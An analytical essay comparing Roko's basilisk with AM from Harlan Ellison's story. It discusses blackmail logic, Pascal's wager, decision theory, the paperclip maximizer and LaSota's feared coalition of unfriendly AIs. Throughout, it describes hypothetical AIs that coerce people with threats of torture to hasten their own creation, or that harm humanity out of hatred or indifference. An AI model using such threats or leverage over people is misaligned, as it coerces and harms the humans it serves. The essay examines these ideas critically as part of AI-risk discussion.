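The story and the argument also carry a similar warning, that people suffer when the makers of an AI do not think hard enough about what they are making. In Ellison's story, humans unintentionally give a war computer a mind and leave it nothing to do with its thoughts. According to LessWrong's wiki, Roko concluded that nobody should build a powerful AI that pursues humanity's considered wishes in a utilitarian way, because it would end up harming the values it was meant to serve.

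### Two machines as gods

Religious readings give the comparison more support. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), the anthropologist Beth Singler treats the basilisk as implicit religion, meaning religious forms of commitment among people who may not consider themselves religious. She examines what the argument owes to older religious arguments and how people come to expect a superintelligence with its own aims. She sees a tension between these religious forms and the people's desire to perfect human rationality, which they regard as the opposite of religion. Ellison uses religious imagery for AM deliberately, including manna and a burning bush, and has Ted call the machine God.

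Singler's title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that a sensible person should live as though God exists, because doing so requires little and refusing risks an infinite loss. The basilisk fits this pattern well. If a machine has probability *p* of existing, would inflict harm *H*, and is certain to spare those who help it, then refusing to help adds *p* × *H* to a person's expected suffering. If *H* is infinite, that outweighs any donation, however small *p* is. With AM, the expected harm is *p* × *H* whether or not the person obeys, so the wager gives no reason to obey.

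Isabel Millar's reading makes the basilisk more like AM. In her doctoral thesis, *The psychoanalysis of artificial intelligence* (2020), which IFLScience quotes, she writes of the basilisk's "vengeful Abrahamic nature". She says it could torture a simulation of you forever "for the sin of putting him at existential risk", and adds that it is "nice, but only if you deserve it". In her version, the offence is against the AI itself, whereas Roko's AI objected to delay because people would die in the meantime.

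Roko did not think his AI's victims deserved punishment, and his choice of victims supports this. The AI might punish donors who had given a good deal, yet spare people who had ignored the subject and given nothing. A vengeful judge would hardly treat the people who gave nothing better than the donors, but a blackmailer would, because a threat can influence only people who are thinking about it.

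In the thesis, Millar also shifts the question about AI from "can it think?" to "does it enjoy?". AM does, since Ted says torture keeps it amused. Nothing in Roko's argument requires his AI to enjoy anything, and a benevolent AI would count the victims' pain as a harm.

### Side by side

The table follows Roko's own version of the basilisk and leaves out the details that later writers added.

| | AM | Roko's basilisk |
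|---|---|---|
| Purpose | War at first, then revenge on humanity | To do what humanity would want on reflection, including saving lives |
| Reason for torture | Hatred of the species that gave it a mind it cannot use | To back up a threat that makes people help it exist sooner |
| Who is targeted | All humans: it kills nearly everyone and keeps five, for no stated reason | People who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income |
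| What obedience buys | Nothing | Safety from the punishment |
| Does knowing about the machine matter? | No | Yes, because the threat works only on people who foresee it |
| What would stop it | Nothing the captives can offer, though death puts them beyond its reach | People who ignore the threat, or an AI with a different goal or way of deciding |

The sharpest difference is that AM punishes people because humans made it, while the basilisk punishes people because they did not help to make it. If an engineer spent her career building a powerful AI, and her neighbour understood the project but refused to take part, AM would have more of a grievance against the engineer, although it would not spare the neighbour. The basilisk would punish the neighbour and spare the engineer, provided she had done enough. Someone who had never heard of the project would be safe from the basilisk but not from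 AM, which killed almost everybody, whatever they knew.

The two machines also give people opposite reasons to act. Someone who fears a machine like AM should try to prevent it, since every helper makes it more likely to exist. Someone who believes the basilisk's threat has a selfish reason to help build it, which is why Roko wanted to change the design before anyone built it. A machine that combined the two would have to resent its own existence and punish people for delaying its creation.

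### Two tests

One way to find out what drives each machine is to remove its supposed reason for torturing people and see whether the torture stops.

If neither machine felt hatred, AM might still have killed people, since its builders designed it for war, but it would have had no reason to keep five of them alive for 109 years. Roko's argument would not change, because it does not depend on how his AI feels about the donors. Tom Chivers called his book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, but in the passage West Coast Stat Views reproduces from it, the AI still threatens people with billions of years of torture.

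Hatred would weaken the basilisk's threat. A blackmailer has to spare the people who pay, or nobody has a reason to pay. An AI that hated humans would be tempted to torture its helpers too, and donors who foresaw this would keep their money. AM would make a poor blackmailer. It lets its prisoners hunt a bird they can't kill and leads them to cans they can't open, so they have no reason to trust any bargain with it.

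Suppose the machines keep their motives, but punishing people has no bearing on what they chose earlier, even through their predictions of the punishment, perhaps because nobody foresaw the AI or everyone who did ignored the threat. Roko's AI would then lose something by punishing them and gain nothing, whether it followed causal or timeless decision theory. AM would continue the torture, which began after people had built it and was never meant to influence their decision to do so.

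This also helps to sort the retellings. Chivers's AI would stop, but the angry being in West Coast Stat Views would continue, and so would an AI that punished people because they deserved it. Those two punish for AM's kind of reason, even if their victims' offence is the one Roko described.

### Replies that miss their target

Someone who confuses the two machines may raise an objection that applies to only one of them. Skeptophilia (2025), a blog, says that fears of a computer "taking a sudden dislike to you" are overblown because a truly sentient AI is nowhere near. The remark is about a television episode in which a computer electrocutes a chief executive, and the blog then turns to the basilisk as another thing people are scaring themselves with. The objection suits the television computer, and it would suit AM, whose torture depends on its being conscious and full of hate. It would not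 answer Roko's argument, because an AI could predict people and carry out a policy without disliking anyone.

Another natural reply is to build a kind AI. This is good advice for the people who built AM, since a machine with a decent purpose and some use for its mind might never have hated them. But Roko assumed that his AI was kind, and worried that kindness might not be enough. The word "friendly" can mislead readers here. As RationalWiki explains, a friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense must preserve what humans value, but it need not be helpful or obedient, or even make people happier. Telling the builders to make the AI kind takes for granted that such an AI would not threaten people with torture, which is what someone has to show to answer Roko. Yudkowsky argued for this directly.

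Other objections apply to the basilisk but not to AM. Torture may waste resources that an AI could use to save lives, but AM has nothing it would rather do. West Coast Stat Views asks whether anyone should be terrified that a character based on them might suffer in a computer simulation. That is a fair question about versions of the basilisk that torture simulated copies, but it doesn't apply to Ted, because AM tortures Ted himself.

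Carl Brown raises a more technical objection to the copies in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, an essay for Internet of Bugs. A brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and he argues that it is chaotic in the mathematical sense, so that differences too small to measure grow into large ones. He concludes that no computer could gather enough information to simulate even one brain accurately. If he is right, the AI could not make exact copies of the dead. It could still punish donors who were alive, and it might learn what they had given from financial records. AM doesn't need copies either. It failed to foresee the killings in the ice caverns even though it had been inside Ted's mind, which fits Brown's view of what computers can predict.

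### An AI that does not care

Many people who worry about AI fear that it might destroy humanity "just as a side-effect of doing whatever else it was doing", as RationalWiki puts it, not that it will hate or blackmail us. The stock example is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything on Earth, including people, to make them. The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger to a hydroelectric project that floods an anthill even though nobody in charge hates ants.

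Both tests would leave such an AI unchanged, because it has no hatred to remove and does not depend on influencing anyone's earlier choices. It would also have no obvious reason to torture people. AM needs living humans to hate, and the basilisk punishes people to make its threat credible, but the paperclip maker needs only their matter. Saying that machines cannot hate therefore does not answer the danger it poses either. Building a kind AI is a good answer, if anyone can work out how.

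IFLScience ends its article by joking that punishment by the basilisk may not be so bad, since an AI could instead wipe everyone out to make paperclips. The basilisk would be better for humanity as a whole, because Roko expected most people to live well under his AI. But extinction may well be better for the person being punished, as in Ellison's story, where a quick death is the kindest thing that happens to anyone.

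### LaSota's coalition

In the blog passage that The New York Times quoted, Ziz LaSota feared a coalition of unfriendly AIs, which she expected to torture her for trying to save the world. Roko's AI punishes people for doing too little to save it, and AM would not have cared whether she tried.

In LessWrong's usage, "unfriendly" includes AIs that are simply indifferent to people, since RationalWiki glosses the term as "not proven Friendly". The coalition's threat doesn't depend on hatred, but it would be pointless if it couldn't influence the choices of the person threatened. It therefore works like the basilisk's threat, though it is meant to stop people from doing what Roko's AI wants them to do.

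Building a friendly AI might prevent LaSota's scenario, though not Roko's, because all the torturers in hers are unfriendly. In his first reply to Roko, Yudkowsky suggested that a friendly AI would probably cancel out the effects of anything people did because of real blackmail, so other AIs would gain nothing by attempting it. His objection about knowledge also seems stronger in LaSota's case, because she would have to predict what a whole group of AIs would do, and whether they would cooperate at all, before anyone had built them.

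### What the story leaves in people's heads

Brown thinks the basilisk affects how the public sees AI. He writes that people outside the industry, even when told not to take the torture seriously, still come away imagining an "impossibly powerful AI" that could conceivably bring people back to life to torture them. He says this "sticks in people's heads" and influences their ideas about AI from then on.

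Brown cites no study that tests this. The closest his essay comes to evidence is a line from Slate, which reported Yudkowsky as saying that the idea gave several LessWrong users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. But those readers belonged to the forum where the argument began, and LessWrong's wiki quotes one user, Gwern, as saying that only a few people there seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Neither remark shows how outsiders react. Retellings that keep the torture and drop the AI's good intentions make Brown's claim more plausible, but they show only what some writers passed on, and their readers may have soon forgotten it.

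Brown complains that people who predict disaster from AI make untestable claims, but his own claim would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could ask people what they expect a superintelligence to want, have them read about the basilisk, and ask again immediately afterward and some weeks later. Some should read a version with Roko's benevolent AI and others a version with an evil one. The impression Brown describes includes the AI's great power and its use of torture but not its purpose, so a story about AM might leave much the same impression.
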